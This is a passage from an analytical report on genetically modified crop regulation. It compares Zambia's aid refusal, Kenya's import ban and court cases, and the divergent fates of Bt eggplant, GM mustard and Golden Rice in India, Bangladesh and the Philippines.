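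The governments had few alternatives because the largest donor gave mainly its own grain. Zerbe points out that Kenya, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda together held more than 1.6 million tonnes of maize, and argues that Washington wanted to spread modified crops in Africa and isolate Europe in their trade dispute. The evidence for such a plan is thin. American food aid had consisted mostly of American crops for nearly fifty years, and officials admitted that the objections surprised them. Zerbe's point about regional supplies is better supported. The WFP bought nearly 400,000 tonnes within the region by April 2003, and estimated that food bought locally with cash arrived in one to three months, compared with three to five for shipments from donors. More cash early on would have made refusal far less dangerous.

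Later writers disagree about why Zambia refused the aid. *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* (2021) blames misinformation from environmental groups. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* (2022) gives more weight to the European market. Bowman's *Sovereignty, Risk and Biotechnology* (2015) draws on interviews with people involved in the decision and on the Zambian press. It finds that fear of particular risks mattered less than control over a technology that the state could no longer regulate because it had lost much of its capacity for agricultural research. American attempts at persuasion made matters worse by addressing Zambian scientists as laypeople. Officials looking back a decade later had reason to describe their decision as principled, but Bowman's explanation fits what Zambian scientists said in 2002 about their own lack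 of expertise.

### Zambian rules after the crisis

The cabinet adopted a biotechnology and biosafety policy in 2003 that forbids approval without "firm and sufficient evidence" that a modified organism or product poses no risk to health, biodiversity or the environment. The policy requires Zambia to refuse under uncertainty, which the Protocol only allows. Its test is also stricter than the Protocol's standard of acceptable or manageable risk, since no regulator can show that a crop carries no risk.

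Legislation followed, and the ban outlasted the emergency. News24's *Zambia refuses GM foods* (2004) reported the deputy agriculture minister saying in June 2004 that Zambia would not accept modified food without proper research on its effects. President Rupiah Banda, who succeeded Mwanawasa in 2008, called for a new debate in 2009, but the policy still amounted to a ban when Broadbent did her research in 2011. The government demanded evidence of safety but restricted the local research that could have supplied it, and Broadbent found that these restrictions had left both sides arguing from foreign data.

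## Kenya's import ban and the court cases that followed

Unlike Zambia, which refused American maize before it had a biosafety law, Kenya had a law and a working regulator when its cabinet banned genetically modified food in November 2012, but the cabinet bypassed both. The cabinet lifted the ban in October 2022, but lawsuits kept the change from taking effect, and in September 2026 modified maize was still barred from the country.

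### The law of 2009

Kenya followed the approach that the Global Environment Facility's programme encouraged. It adopted a biotechnology policy in 2006, and parliament passed the Biosafety Act in 2009. The Act set up the National Biosafety Authority to decide on every use of a modified organism. By the time of the ban, the Authority had developed regulations on contained use, release into the environment, imports and exports, and labelling.

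Roy Mugiira, then the Authority's chief executive, described its procedure in evidence summarised in Kenya Law's report of *Law Society of Kenya v Attorney General & 3 others* (2023). Staff check that an application is complete, send it to other government regulators and outside scientists, and publish a summary in at least two national newspapers. Comments are due within 30 days. The Authority then assesses the risk and must approve or reject the application within 150 days of receiving it, a little over half the time the Cartagena Protocol allows.

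For maize, the applicants were the Kenya Agricultural and Livestock Research Organization (KALRO), a state body, and the African Agricultural Technology Foundation (AATF), a Nairobi non-profit that brings patented farm technology to African smallholders. They ran the greenhouse and field trials themselves, so one Kenyan state body was checking data that another had helped to produce.

### A study of 200 rats

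On 8 November 2012 the cabinet told the public health minister, Beth Mugo, to use public health law to ban open cultivation of modified crops and imports of modified food and animal feed. The ban was to last until a review had examined the long-term effects on human health. The cabinet did this even though the Biosafety Act was already in force, as Kenya's Court of Appeal noted in *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025).

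Mugo's case for a ban relied on a paper by a French team led by the biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini, published seven weeks earlier in the journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. The team divided 200 rats into 20 single-sex groups of ten and followed them for two years, roughly a rat's lifetime. For each sex, three groups ate feed containing 11, 22 or 33 per cent of a maize modified to survive the weedkiller Roundup. Three more ate the same maize from fields sprayed with Roundup, three drank water containing Roundup, and one control group got neither the maize nor the weedkiller. The paper reported more tumours and earlier deaths among the treated rats, and its photographs of animals with large tumours circulated worldwide.

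The groups were too small to support these conclusions. Two of the ten control females died early, against seven of ten in the maize-fed groups with the most early deaths. If the maize had no effect, a gap that wide would still appear by chance in about 7 of every 100 comparisons, and the study had nine treated groups of females to compare with the controls. This strain of rat also often develops tumours in old age without any treatment. International guidelines for cancer studies call for at least 50 animals of each sex in each group.

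The European Food Safety Authority had published a first critical review in early October, a month before the cabinet met. In March 2013 the journal printed more than two dozen critical responses, and in January 2014 it retracted the paper as inconclusive, though the editor had found no fraud. Another journal, *Environmental Sciences Europe*, republished the study later in 2014, relying on the first journal's peer review.

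The retraction did not show that modified maize was safe, and the Protocol's precaution clause still allowed Kenya to refuse imports. But the study covered only one maize, which tolerates a weedkiller, while Kenyan researchers were testing a different maize that resists insects. The cabinet banned every modified food crop because of the study, although the Biosafety Act requires the Authority to judge each product separately.

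Ministers probably did not ask the Authority first. In Mugiira's account, Mugo recommended the ban, the Kenya Medical Research Institute supported the recommendation and the president endorsed it. Mugiira describes no role for his own agency in the decision. He called the Séralini study the only basis for the ban, yet the ban stayed in place for more than eight years after the study was retracted. A task force under Professor Kihumbu Thairu reported to the government in 2014. The cabinet cited the task force's recommendations when it lifted the ban, but the government has never published the report.

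### Maize and cotton during the ban

The Authority kept accepting applications during the ban. After greenhouse and confined field trials in Kenya, KALRO and the AATF applied on 18 June 2015 to release Bt maize containing MON 810, an insect-resistance trait from the American company Monsanto. The Authority advertised the application in July and held a public forum in August. Under the 150-day rule, it had until mid-November 2015 to decide.

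The National Biosafety Authority at first approved only part of the request. The applicants could grow the maize in national performance trials, which compare new varieties in several places before the government lets companies sell them, and collect data on the grain's composition. In June 2021 the Kenya Plant Health Inspectorate Service (KEPHIS), which regulates seed, recommended several of the varieties for release. The Authority gave full approval, valid for ten years, on 12 October 2022, nine days after the cabinet lifted the ban and more than seven years after the application.

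Cotton moved faster because the government made an exception for it. The Genetic Literacy Project's *As record-breaking drought persists, legal battle rages over approving GMO grain* (2023) reports that the government permitted Bt cotton in 2019. Farmers could buy the seed from January 2020, according to Milling MEA's *Win for science as Kenyan court paves way for GM- crops*. The case against modified food was based on human health, a weaker objection to cotton, which people grow mainly for its fibre. The exception also showed that ministers could have exempted other crops one at a time.

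### The lawsuits

On 3 October 2022, during a severe drought, the cabinet lifted the ban and authorised the cultivation and import of white modified maize. Paul Mwangi, a lawyer, sued ten days later. Four people in the western town of Kitale, the Kenya Peasants League (an organisation of small farmers) and the Law Society of Kenya had also sued by January 2023. The High Court joined some of these petitions to a 2015 petition from a farmers' group that had feared the government would lift the ban. A Uganda-based group also sued Kenya in the regional East African Court of Justice, in *Centre for Food and Adequate Living Rights v. The Attorney General* (2023), arguing that modified seed would contaminate fields in neighbouring states.

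Most of the dates below come from the Court of Appeal's 2025 ruling. *Court of Appeal Upholds Ban on GMOs Importation* (Olage, 2023) reports the March 2023 refusal, and Kenya News Agency's *KPL champions indigenous seeds, opposes GMOs ahead of key court ruling* gives the judgment date.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2022 | High Court, Nairobi | Extends interim orders against the lifting of the ban until it has heard the case |
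| 31 March 2023 | Court of Appeal | Refuses the attorney general's request to cancel those orders |
| 12 October 2023 | Environment and Land Court | Dismisses the Law Society's petition, but the High Court's orders continue |
| 7 November 2024 | High Court, Nairobi | Strikes out the other petitions, which ends its interim orders |
| 7 March 2025 | Court of Appeal | Forbids further steps to allow imports until it has decided the appeal |
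| 24 April 2026 | Court of Appeal | Date set for judgment |

The December 2022 court order prevented the Authority from releasing 11 tonnes of Bt maize seed in February 2023, which the government had ordered. The judge, Mugure Thande, justified the court order by the precautionary principle and said it would last while the court heard expert witnesses on health and the environment. The court never heard them, because a different judge struck out the case nearly two years later.

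Only the Law Society's case reached a full judgment. Justice Oscar Angote found that the Authority had consulted the public on Bt maize in 2015 and that no law required the cabinet to consult anyone before changing its policy. He added that nobody had consulted the public before the 2012 ban either. He concluded that Kenya's laws could identify and manage the risks of modified crops, but he did not rule on whether the crops are safe, since the Law Society had not asked him to. He also held that the maize still needed a licence from the National Environment Management Authority before anyone could plant it commercially.

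The other petitions failed on procedural grounds. In June 2023 Justice Thande had refused to merge them with the Law Society's case because they raised different issues that belonged in a different court. Her successor, Justice Mugambi, decided in November 2024 that Angote's judgment had settled the same question, so he could not hear the petitions. The petitioners appealed, arguing that Thande's ruling prevented him from reaching that conclusion.

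The Court of Appeal therefore had to decide whether to keep modified food out while it considered a dispute about procedure. It kept the food out because letting it in would be hard to undo. The government's side had not disputed that modified crops reproduce, crossbreed with other varieties and become nearly impossible to remove once farmers adopt them. The judges thought a wait of "a couple of months" was worthwhile and ordered a fast hearing, but the date they eventually set for judgment was more than 13 months away. In June 2026, *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* (Leny, 2026) still presented the March 2025 injunction as the latest ruling on imports. That September, in allAfrica's *Drought-Hit Kenya Should Lift Ban On GMO Maize Imports* (2026), the South African economist Wandile Sihlobo was still urging Kenya to open its market.

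A separate case in the western city of Kisumu concerns a newer Bt maize, MON 89034, which the Authority approved in 2025, again on an application from KALRO and the AATF. Four people sued on grounds that include health, food safety and property rights. Justice Joe Omido temporarily barred the Authority from approving modified maize varieties, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Temporarily Stops Govt From Handling, Transferring, or Using GMO Maize*. He finished hearing witnesses in June 2026, and written arguments were due by July, according to Wanja's *NBA tells court it is fully capable of regulating GMOs in Kenya*.

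### Why the maize took so long

The cabinet's ban lasted almost ten years, but it delayed Bt maize by less than that, because the applicants filed in 2015 and needed several seasons of trials in any case. The clearest delay is the 16 months between KEPHIS's recommendation in June 2021 and the Authority's approval. The ban may also have slowed the trials, since nobody could be sure that a successful variety would reach farmers.

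Little of the delay came from missing rules, because the main regulations existed before the ban. The law was unclear, however, about how the Biosafety Act fitted with environmental licensing until Angote ruled in 2023 that the Authority decides first and the environmental studies and licence come afterwards. This sequence slows approval because the two reviews cannot run at the same time. A year after the Authority's approval, the maize was still waiting to go before the committee that releases new crop varieties, so farmers would not have had the seed immediately even without the lawsuits.

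Since December 2022 the courts have been the main obstacle to imports. A nationwide order was in place for all but four months, November 2024 to March 2025, of the period between then and the planned judgment in April 2026. Seed and feed companies began preparing to import during those four months, according to a US Department of Agriculture report summarised by OFI Magazine. Judges granted the orders as interim measures, to prevent a possibly irreversible step before a trial. The petitioners complained of poor public participation, but no court stopped the maize for that reason, and the one judge who ruled on the complaint rejected it.

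The Authority also had staffing trouble, mostly in its leadership. Its board suspended Mugiira in July 2024 and made Nehemiah Ngetich acting chief executive. Affidavits in *Mwangi & another v National Biosafety Authority & 13 others* (2025), published by Kenya Law, describe what followed. Mugiira challenged his suspension and left under a settlement in June 2025. The board said it could not recruit a successor because the government planned to merge the Authority with KEPHIS and had frozen hiring. The Public Service Commission found that Ngetich lacked the required five years in senior management. By July 2026 the Authority had another acting chief executive, Ann Karimi. That month, as allAfrica's *NBA Tightens GMO Import Rules, Requires Mandatory Clearance* (2026) reported, she instructed border agencies to have the Authority clear every modified import, which a 2009 rule already required.

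None of this seems to have delayed the maize much, since the Authority approved the first Bt maize within days of the ban ending and the second during the leadership dispute. The more serious concern is independence, because a regulator without a permanent head, awaiting a merger with another agency, is poorly placed to resist ministers who want a particular decision.

### Estimates of the cost

The most cited estimate, from Justus Wesseler and colleagues' *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2017), is that Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives by adopting Bt maize in 2006, as developers once expected. The study also modelled a disease-resistant banana and an insect-resistant cowpea. The maize estimate assumes that farmers take up the crop gradually, that it reduces losses to insects, and that the extra food reduces deaths from malnutrition.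 The effect on deaths is the hardest of these to measure.

Their method also gives waiting some value, because the regulator may learn whether a feared risk is real. Delay is worthwhile if the harm it might avert outweighs the benefits lost meanwhile and new evidence is likely to arrive soon. Kenya's ban did poorly by this standard after 2014, because the government neither published its own review nor commissioned an experiment that could have settled the health question.

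A 2024 estimate put the cost to Kenya of a five-year delay in introducing modified crops at 157 million dollars. The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours agricultural biotechnology, produced it with the AATF and the campaign group Alliance for Science. The AATF is a joint applicant for Bt maize, so it has a stake in a large figure. Like Wesseler's estimate, this one depends on how many farmers would buy the seed and how much of their crop it would save.

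Milling MEA's *Kenyan scientists defend voluntary adoption of Bt maize* reports a claim from the Kisumu case that insects called stem borers destroy more than 400,000 tonnes of Kenyan maize a year, worth over 90 million dollars. As a rough estimate, if Bt maize covered half the crop and prevented 70 per cent of the losses there, Kenya would gain about 140,000 tonnes a year, or 3.5 per cent of the four million tonnes it needs. The gain would be larger if the maize also controlled the fall armyworm, a caterpillar that reached Kenya in 2016 and reportedly destroyed 134,000 tonnes in 2017.

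Such a gain would be useful but small beside the shortage of 2026. After drought ruined the harvest, Sihlobo put Kenya's import needs at about two million tonnes, and insect resistance does not save a crop that has had no rain. In a drought year, the import ban probably costs Kenya more than the loss of that gain. South Africa grows white maize, the kind Kenyans eat, but much of it is modified, so Kenya has fewer sellers to choose from and may pay more. South Africa, which is Sihlobo's own country, would benefit from the sales.

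### The objections of farmers' groups and campaigners

Opponents of the maize say these calculations start from the wrong problem. Leny reports their argument that Kenyan farmers already have access to high-yielding hybrid seed, and that yields stay low because farmers use little fertiliser, their soils are exhausted, and credit and advice are hard to get. Stephen Mugo, a seed breeder who testified for the maize in Kisumu, gave this argument some support when he told the court that yields depend on genetics, soil, water and weed control, with modified traits as one tool among several. This weakens any estimate that assumes trial results will carry over to poor farms, but it does not show that the seed would fail to reduce insect damage.

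Many of these groups care more about control over seed than about yield. Anne Maina of the Biodiversity and Biosafety Association of Kenya has called seed sovereignty, the right of farmers to save and exchange seed, a fight "against corporate control over our livelihoods and food systems". Fear of losing that right had a basis in Kenyan law even without modified crops. Farmers who sold or exchanged unregistered seed faced up to two years in prison and a fine of a million shillings, according to Farmer's Weekly's *Kenyan farmers granted reprieve in seed-saving dispute*. Fifteen smallholders persuaded the High Court to remove the criminal penalties in November 2025, and KEPHIS gave notice of an appeal.

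The critics have a stronger case on consultation than the Law Society's defeat suggests. The Authority invited comments on Bt maize in 2015, seven years before the cabinet changed its policy. Nobody outside the government could examine the task force report that ministers relied on. Angote rejected the complaint about access to information because the Law Society had never requested the information in writing, so he did not rule on whether the government should have published it.

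Some farmers want the seed. In AgWeb's *Delayed Planting of Genetically Modified Crops in Kenya is Costly*, a Kenyan farmer with 25 acres blames the lawsuits for keeping biotech crops from him. Mugo told the Kisumu court that nobody would have to plant them. He also said that pollen from Bt maize would not eliminate traditional varieties and might give them useful resistance to pests. But a farmer who wants to keep an old variety unchanged would consider that new trait a harm, and the pollen can come from a neighbour's field. The Law Society argued that Kenya had no rules on keeping the two kinds of maize apart or on who pays when they mix.

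## One modified eggplant in India, Bangladesh and the Philippines

Zambia and Kenya judged different products in different decades, so it is hard to tell how much of each outcome came from their rules. Bt eggplant allows a closer comparison. Regulators in India, Bangladesh and the Philippines examined eggplants carrying the same inserted gene, using much of the same safety evidence, and all three approved them. Of the three countries, only Bangladesh lets farmers grow the crop today, because an Indian minister stopped it in 2010 and a Philippine court did so in 2024.

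### The pest, the gene and the shared tests

The fruit and shoot borer is a moth whose larvae tunnel into the stems and fruit of the eggplant, which South Asians call brinjal and Filipinos call talong. Infestations can destroy up to 86 per cent of a crop, according to Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues in *Impact study demonstrates Bt brinjal (eggplant) helps farmers earn more*. The entomologist Anthony Shelton told the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) that ordinary insecticides work poorly because the larvae hide inside the plant. Farmers respond by spraying very often.

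The Indian seed company Mahyco gave the plant a Bt gene called cry1Ac, whose protein kills the larvae as they feed. All the eggplants in this comparison descend from a single insertion of that gene, or "event", which Mahyco named EE-1. A USAID-funded project passed the event to public institutes in Bangladesh and the Philippines, whose breeders crossed it into local varieties.

A country can reuse some tests done elsewhere on a modified eggplant. The position of the new DNA, the new protein's resemblance to known toxins and allergens, and the health of animals that eat the fruit should not vary from one country to the next. Other questions depend on the country, such as which insects live in the fields and whether the crop can cross with wild relatives. The University of the Philippines Los Baños (UPLB), which developed the Philippine version, ran field trials at home and had laboratories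 compare the fruit's nutrients with those of ordinary eggplant. It took much of the other evidence from studies that regulators elsewhere had already reviewed.

### India's hearings and moratorium

India's Genetic Engineering Approval Committee cleared Mahyco's modified eggplant on 14 October 2009, six days after receiving a report from its expert committee. According to the Deccan Herald, scientists had spent five years developing the crop and regulators another four assessing it. It would have been India's first modified food crop.

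The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, put the approval on hold. He immediately published the expert report, asked for comments by the end of December and promised hearings, according to the text in Outlook India's *A Moratorium On The Release Of Bt-Brinjal*. He held hearings in seven cities in January and February 2010. About 8,000 people attended, according to the Centre for Science and Environment's *Moratorium on Bt brinjal*. West Bengal, Bihar, Orissa and Andhra Pradesh, which grow much of the country's eggplant, wrote to ask him to defer the decision. The Drug Controller General and the Indian Council of Medical Research recommended exhaustive food safety tests first.

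On 9 February, three days after the last hearing, Ramesh imposed a moratorium. Ramesh (2010) told parliament that it would last until independent studies had established the crop's long-term safety for health and the environment "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals". He singled out the risk that pollen from a modified crop might alter the genetic diversity of India's eggplants, which exist in thousands of cultivated and wild forms. A later government answer to parliament lists further concerns from the hearings, including the durability of the technology, consumer choice and labelling, and whether the regulatory process was adequate. It also cites the opposition of state governments.

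Ramesh also saw "no hurry" to introduce the crop on grounds of food security, and he wanted the government to use the pause to set up an independent regulator. A bill to create one reached parliament in 2013 but lapsed the following year. The existing committee changed the word "Approval" in its name to "Appraisal", which fits what happened in 2010, when its approval was not final.

C. Kameswara Rao, who heads an Indian foundation that promotes biotechnology, accused the minister, Jairam Ramesh, of bias and of lacking scientific reasons, in a review that Technology Networks summarised. His complaint has some merit on safety, because Ramesh's decision identified no test that the crop had failed. Ramesh had the better case on process, since a national medical council wanted more testing and the company that would sell the seed was behind the application. The moratorium's wording is its weakest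 part, because no study can establish that the public is satisfied. Ramesh also set no deadline for trying to show this, and the moratorium is now in its seventeenth year.

### The same dispute over mustard

India had a similar dispute over Dhara Mustard Hybrid-11 (DMH-11), a crop developed by public scientists at the University of Delhi. Its inserted genes make high-yielding hybrid seed easier to produce and let the plant survive a weedkiller. The case for it was partly economic, because India imports about 65 per cent of its edible oil.

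The committee recommended releasing the mustard on 18 October 2022, and this time the environment ministry agreed a week later, according to the National Herald's *GM mustard*. Campaigners challenged the approval in the Supreme Court, and the government promised not to act on it while the court heard the case. Also in October 2022, Australia's gene technology regulator licensed a modified Indian mustard with comparable traits from the company BASF, and found the risk to people and the environment negligible.

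The two Indian judges disagreed on 23 July 2024. Justice B.V. Nagarathna struck down the approval for violating the precautionary principle, while Justice Sanjay Karol upheld it because he found that the committee had properly considered the matter, according to Manupatra's *Gene Campaign & Another v. Union of India & Others*. Drishti IAS's *SC Verdict on GM Mustard Approval* (2024) reports that Nagarathna objected to the committee's failure to rely on Indian studies. A country that follows her view cannot save much work by using foreign evidence. Both judges told the government to write a national policy on modified crops and involve the states in it, Bar and Bench reported. They sent the disagreement to the Chief Justice so that a larger bench could hear the case afresh.

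Since then the politicians have reopened the question. A panel of ministers began reviewing modified food crops in February 2026, starting with field trials of the mustard, partly because poultry feed had become expensive. Yet *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026), published in December, still describes the government as undecided. It quotes the US Department of Agriculture's finding a year earlier that Bt cotton was the only modified crop India allowed farmers to grow. (Unapproved herbicide-tolerant cotton covers up to 30 per cent of the cotton area, according to the Hindustan Times' *HTBt cotton covers up to 30% of India’s cotton area* (2026).)

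*Roundtable calls for science-based steps to expedite safe adoption* (IANS, 2026) reports that seed companies and public scientists called for deadlines on approval decisions at a meeting in July 2026. In November the trade minister, Piyush Goyal, promised that India would never import genetically modified products (*India will never allow imports of genetically modified products*, Business Standard, 2026). India already allows imports of oil from modified soybeans and canola, so the promise reflects the government's politics more than its current rules.

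### Bangladesh's staged release

In Bangladesh the state was both the developer and the regulator. The Bangladesh Agricultural Research Institute (BARI) put the EE-1 gene into local varieties, and on 30 October 2013 the National Committee on Biosafety approved four of them. The conditions included a field management plan, training, emergency arrangements and labels on the fruit at market. The agriculture minister, Matia Chowdhury, strongly supported the crop and handed seedlings to the first 20 farmers in January 2014.

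Officials expanded planting in steps over the next four years, to 108 farmers in the second season and about 27,000 by 2018, roughly a sixth of the country's 150,000 eggplant growers. Starting small gave BARI a chance to correct mistakes and to teach farmers to plant a border of ordinary eggplant. The border slows the spread of resistance to the toxin because borers that feed there are not exposed to it. The new varieties are not hybrids, so farmers can save the seed, whereas Indian farmers would have had to buy Mahyco's hybrid seed again each season.

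The first season went badly for some of the 20 farms. Local newspapers and UBINIG, a Bangladeshi research and campaign group, reported dead plants and disappointing harvests. Supporters blamed bacterial wilt, which the gene does not protect against. UBINIG also complained that the fruit was sold without the labels the approval required. Twenty farms are far too few to show whether the seed was at fault. The missing labels matter more than the early losses, because when a committee does not enforce its conditions, the approval is looser in practice than the one it announced.

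### What the field trial measured

Better evidence came from a randomized trial that the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) in Washington ran in four districts of north-western Bangladesh in the winter of 2017–18. The researchers chose 1,200 farmers in 200 villages and randomly selected which villages would receive Bt seedlings. Farmers in the other villages grew the same variety without the gene. Because the selection was random, better soil or more skilful farmers cannot easily explain the results.

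*The Impacts of GM Foods* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2021) found that the gene raised yields by 3,564 kilograms a hectare, or 51 per cent, which implies a rise from about 7 tonnes to 10.5. Farmers picked more fruit and threw less of it away. Spending on pesticide fell by 7,175 taka (85 dollars) a hectare, or 37.5 per cent. Farmers also got a better price, and their net revenue more than doubled.

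IFPRI's earlier summary of the same trial reported a 42 per cent gain in yield, a 95 per cent fall in infestation and about 400 dollars more profit per hectare. The working paper *Economic and health impacts of genetically modified eggplant* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2019) reported a 47 per cent saving on pesticide. The figures come from the same fields, so the differences between them reflect choices in the analysis, and the gains are large whichever figures are used.

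People in households growing the Bt crop reported 10 per cent fewer symptoms of the kind pesticides cause. The health results are less certain, though, because farmers knew which crop they had, and people who expect a safer crop may notice fewer symptoms. The trial also covered only one variety in one season, in districts chosen partly because many farmers there grow winter eggplant, and it could not show how long the borer would remain susceptible to the Bt toxin.

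CGIAR, the international research network to which IFPRI belongs, calls the evaluation independent. But by CGIAR's own account, BARI, which bred the crop, was a partner in the evaluation, and USAID, which had paid for the crop's development, also funded the evaluation. Random assignment limits how much a sponsor's hopes can affect the result, but a replication by a group with no stake in the crop would still be useful.

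### The first Philippine lawsuit

In September 2009, a few weeks before India's committee cleared the same event, UPLB applied to run field trials. It received its permits in 2010. In April 2012 the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others asked the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan (Filipino for "nature"), a court order that protects the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology. A citizens' group can seek the writ on behalf of other people and can go directly to the Supreme Court. It must show that an unlawful act or omission threatens environmental damage serious enough to harm the life, health or property of people in at least two cities or provinces.

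The Supreme Court issued the writ within a week and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear evidence. In May 2013 the appeals judges ordered the trials to stop. The Supreme Court upheld that order on 8 December 2015. It also struck down the agriculture department's 2002 rules on modified crops and froze every new application until the government replaced the rules.

Seven months later the Supreme Court reversed itself. It dismissed the case as moot and declined to say whether the eggplant was safe. The trials had finished and their permits had expired before the appeals judges ruled in 2013. Meanwhile five government departments had issued joint rules that addressed several of the court's criticisms. The new rules required an outside panel of scientists with no ties to applicants, and an elected local official on the committee that oversees each trial.

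The reversal left UPLB free to use its trial data. It also showed that lawsuits are poorly suited to disputes over field trials, because a trial can finish while the judges are still hearing witnesses.

### Golden Rice and the second lawsuit

Golden Rice went through the new rules first. It carries genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, developed it locally with the International Rice Research Institute to help people whose diet is mostly rice. Government lawyers said it could supply 30 to 50 per cent of a person's daily vitamin A requirement. Opponents replied that vegetables already supply the vitamin and that the beta-carotene breaks down quickly in storage.

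PhilRice applied for field trials in February 2017. It received a trial permit in May 2019, a permit for use as food that December and a permit for commercial growing on 21 July 2021, almost four and a half years after it first applied. UPLB's eggplant was approved as food that same day and for commercial growing on 18 October 2022.

MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others had filed a second petition the day before. They had been objecting since 2017, when they asked the Bureau of Plant Industry, which issues the permits, for a formal hearing to present evidence. The agriculture secretary dismissed their appeal in June 2022, saying that the bureau had posted the applications online and that expert panels had assessed the risks.

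The Supreme Court again issued the writ and sent the case to the Court of Appeals, which heard the experts for both sides in joint sessions and ruled for the petitioners on 17 April 2024. The court revoked the permit for growing Golden Rice and ordered UPLB to stop planting the eggplant. It barred planting of either crop until government agencies submitted proof of safety and of compliance with the law.

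### The standard of proof

In an ordinary lawsuit, the person who alleges harm has to prove it. The Philippine rules for environmental cases differ when scientists cannot be fully certain whether an activity causes damage. Judges must then apply the precautionary principle and give the right to a healthful ecology "the benefit of the doubt". The burden of evidence shifts to those who want to change the existing situation, in this case the regulators and the two institutes.

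The rule is meant as a last resort. Its official commentary limits it to cases where harm is uncertain, possibly irreversible and possibly serious. The appeals judges took the disagreement among the experts before them as showing that all three conditions were met. They accepted that a comprehensive literature shows modified foods to be safe, but thought that serious risk could not be ruled out, given the petitioners' studies and anecdotes.

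Some of that evidence was weak. A community doctor testified that skin complaints had become more common in villages near Bt maize, but conceded that he had not done a complete study. Another witness told the judges that Bt cotton had led to 20,000 farmer suicides in India and that India banned Bt eggplant as a result. Suicides are not on the list of concerns that the Indian government gave parliament, and the respondents' experts said that peer-reviewed work had disproved the link. The petitioners also cited a yield loss in Golden Rice, but a PhilRice witness said the loss was in a different event.

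Any well-organised opponent can establish uncertainty if disagreement between witnesses is enough to do so. The government's lawyers argued that the petitioners had not shown damage in even one province, which would normally have mattered a great deal.

The judges' criticism of the regulators' conduct was better supported. An assessor testified that his committee reviewed the scientific literature but ran no experiments. "We see no reason to repeat" the food tests, he said, because rice is the same everywhere. This is sensible for a regulator with little money, but it makes the regulator dependent on what others choose to study. The government planned to watch for insects becoming resistant but had no system for detecting illness among people who ate the crops. Neither product needed a label, and the reporting duties seemed to end with the first seed producer, so officials could lose track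 of seed that farmers resold.

The judges also found that when PhilRice applied in 2017, the committee overseeing its trial in Isabela province had no one serving on it as an elected local official. PhilRice asked to add one eight days after receiving its permit. One original member did hold elected village office, but she had signed as president of a women's club federation, and the judges refused to count her. They held that the lack of a member serving in that role invalidated the trial permit, and therefore the growing permit that depended on it.

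That fault concerned only Golden Rice. The order against the eggplant rested on scientific uncertainty and on the weak monitoring.

### After the Philippine ruling

The April judgment also froze all applications for modified organisms, including those for imports. Both sides objected, and the petitioners asked for a change, noting that the Philippines imports such products, the Inquirer reported. On 15 August 2024 the judges lifted the freeze because they had heard evidence on only two crops, according to BusinessWorld's *Court of Appeals narrows scope of GMO ruling after gov’t motion*.

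By the end of April, fifty members of the national science academy had signed a statement complaining that the decision "unnecessarily delays" overdue innovations (NAST PHL, 2024). PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court and asked it to suspend the ruling. In December 2025 the ruling was still in force, the justices were still reviewing it, and government projects supporting the two crops had stopped, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

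Other modified crops continued as before. Farmers were growing modified maize on 741,000 hectares in early 2025, and the government approved a rice high in iron and zinc for commercial growing in April 2026. *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), published by the biotechnology promoter ISAAA, describes a seminar that ISAAA held for judges that autumn with CropLife Philippines, an industry association. Representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals attended, and the programme included a visit to a seed plant. Judges need to understand the science, but the industry whose products come before them is a poor choice to teach it.

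An official at the seminar said standard evaluations take 35 to 40 working days. The appeals judges had criticised a limit of that length as suited to business licences. A bureau official had told them that the count pauses whenever assessors ask for more information, so reviews actually take six or seven months.

### Why three approvals ended differently

| | India | Bangladesh | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
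| Applicant for Bt eggplant | Mahyco, a private company | BARI, a state institute | UPLB, a state university |
| Regulator's approval | October 2009 | October 2013 | July 2021 as food, October 2022 for growing |
| Who overruled the regulator | Environment minister | Nobody | Court of Appeals |
| Consultation | Seven national hearings after the approval | Nothing on that scale | Public notices and local forums |
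| Position | Moratorium since February 2010 | On farms since 2014 | Court order against growing since April 2024 |

Every regulator that assessed the eggplant's safety approved it, so the safety evidence explains little of the difference in outcomes. The outcomes diverged after approval, depending on who could reopen the decision. In India, a minister could do so without finding any error in the committee's work. In the Philippines, a citizens' group could challenge the approval directly in the highest court. In Bangladesh, the government wanted the crop, which its own institute had bred, and nobody with the power to stop the release did so.

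Public ownership may have helped in Bangladesh, since it removed the fear that a company would control the seed. But it did not protect the Philippine eggplant, Golden Rice or the Delhi mustard, which also came from public institutions.

The timing of consultation also mattered. Ramesh held his hearings after the committee had finished, so they could only confirm or overturn its decision. People who attend such meetings are also unlikely to be a fair sample of the farmers and shoppers a crop would affect. In the Philippines, UPLB held village forums, and two local councils debated the Golden Rice trials and supported them. But the national organisations that wanted to dispute the evidence never got the proceeding they requested, and they later disputed it in court. A hearing in 2017 might not have satisfied them, but it would have tested their evidence before PhilRice had spent years on trials.

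Social and economic arguments entered the Indian and Philippine decisions in different ways. Ramesh openly considered whether India needed the crop and found little need. Philippine rules require experts to report on social, ethical and cultural effects, and those experts had not objected to approval. In court, a certified organic rice farmer explained that his standard forbids modified crops, so he could lose his livelihood to stray pollen or seed. This harm is more concrete than most of the health claims, and a rule on separation distances and compensation could address it without a ban.

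Supporters and opponents disagreed most deeply over what to compare the eggplant with. Supporters compared it with the eggplant people already eat, which farmers spray heavily. Opponents compared it with eggplant from mixed organic farms that need no insecticide, and one of their experts dismissed the comparison with sprayed eggplant as "poison with poison". For most growers the sprayed crop is the realistic alternative, and the Bangladeshi trial measured the difference between it and the modified crop. The Philippine precaution rule provides no clear way to weigh the benefit of replacing sprayed eggplant. It lists threats to life or health, unfairness to present or future generations, and harm to the environment, and the judges applied these factors to the new crop but not to the insecticide that farmers would go on using without it.

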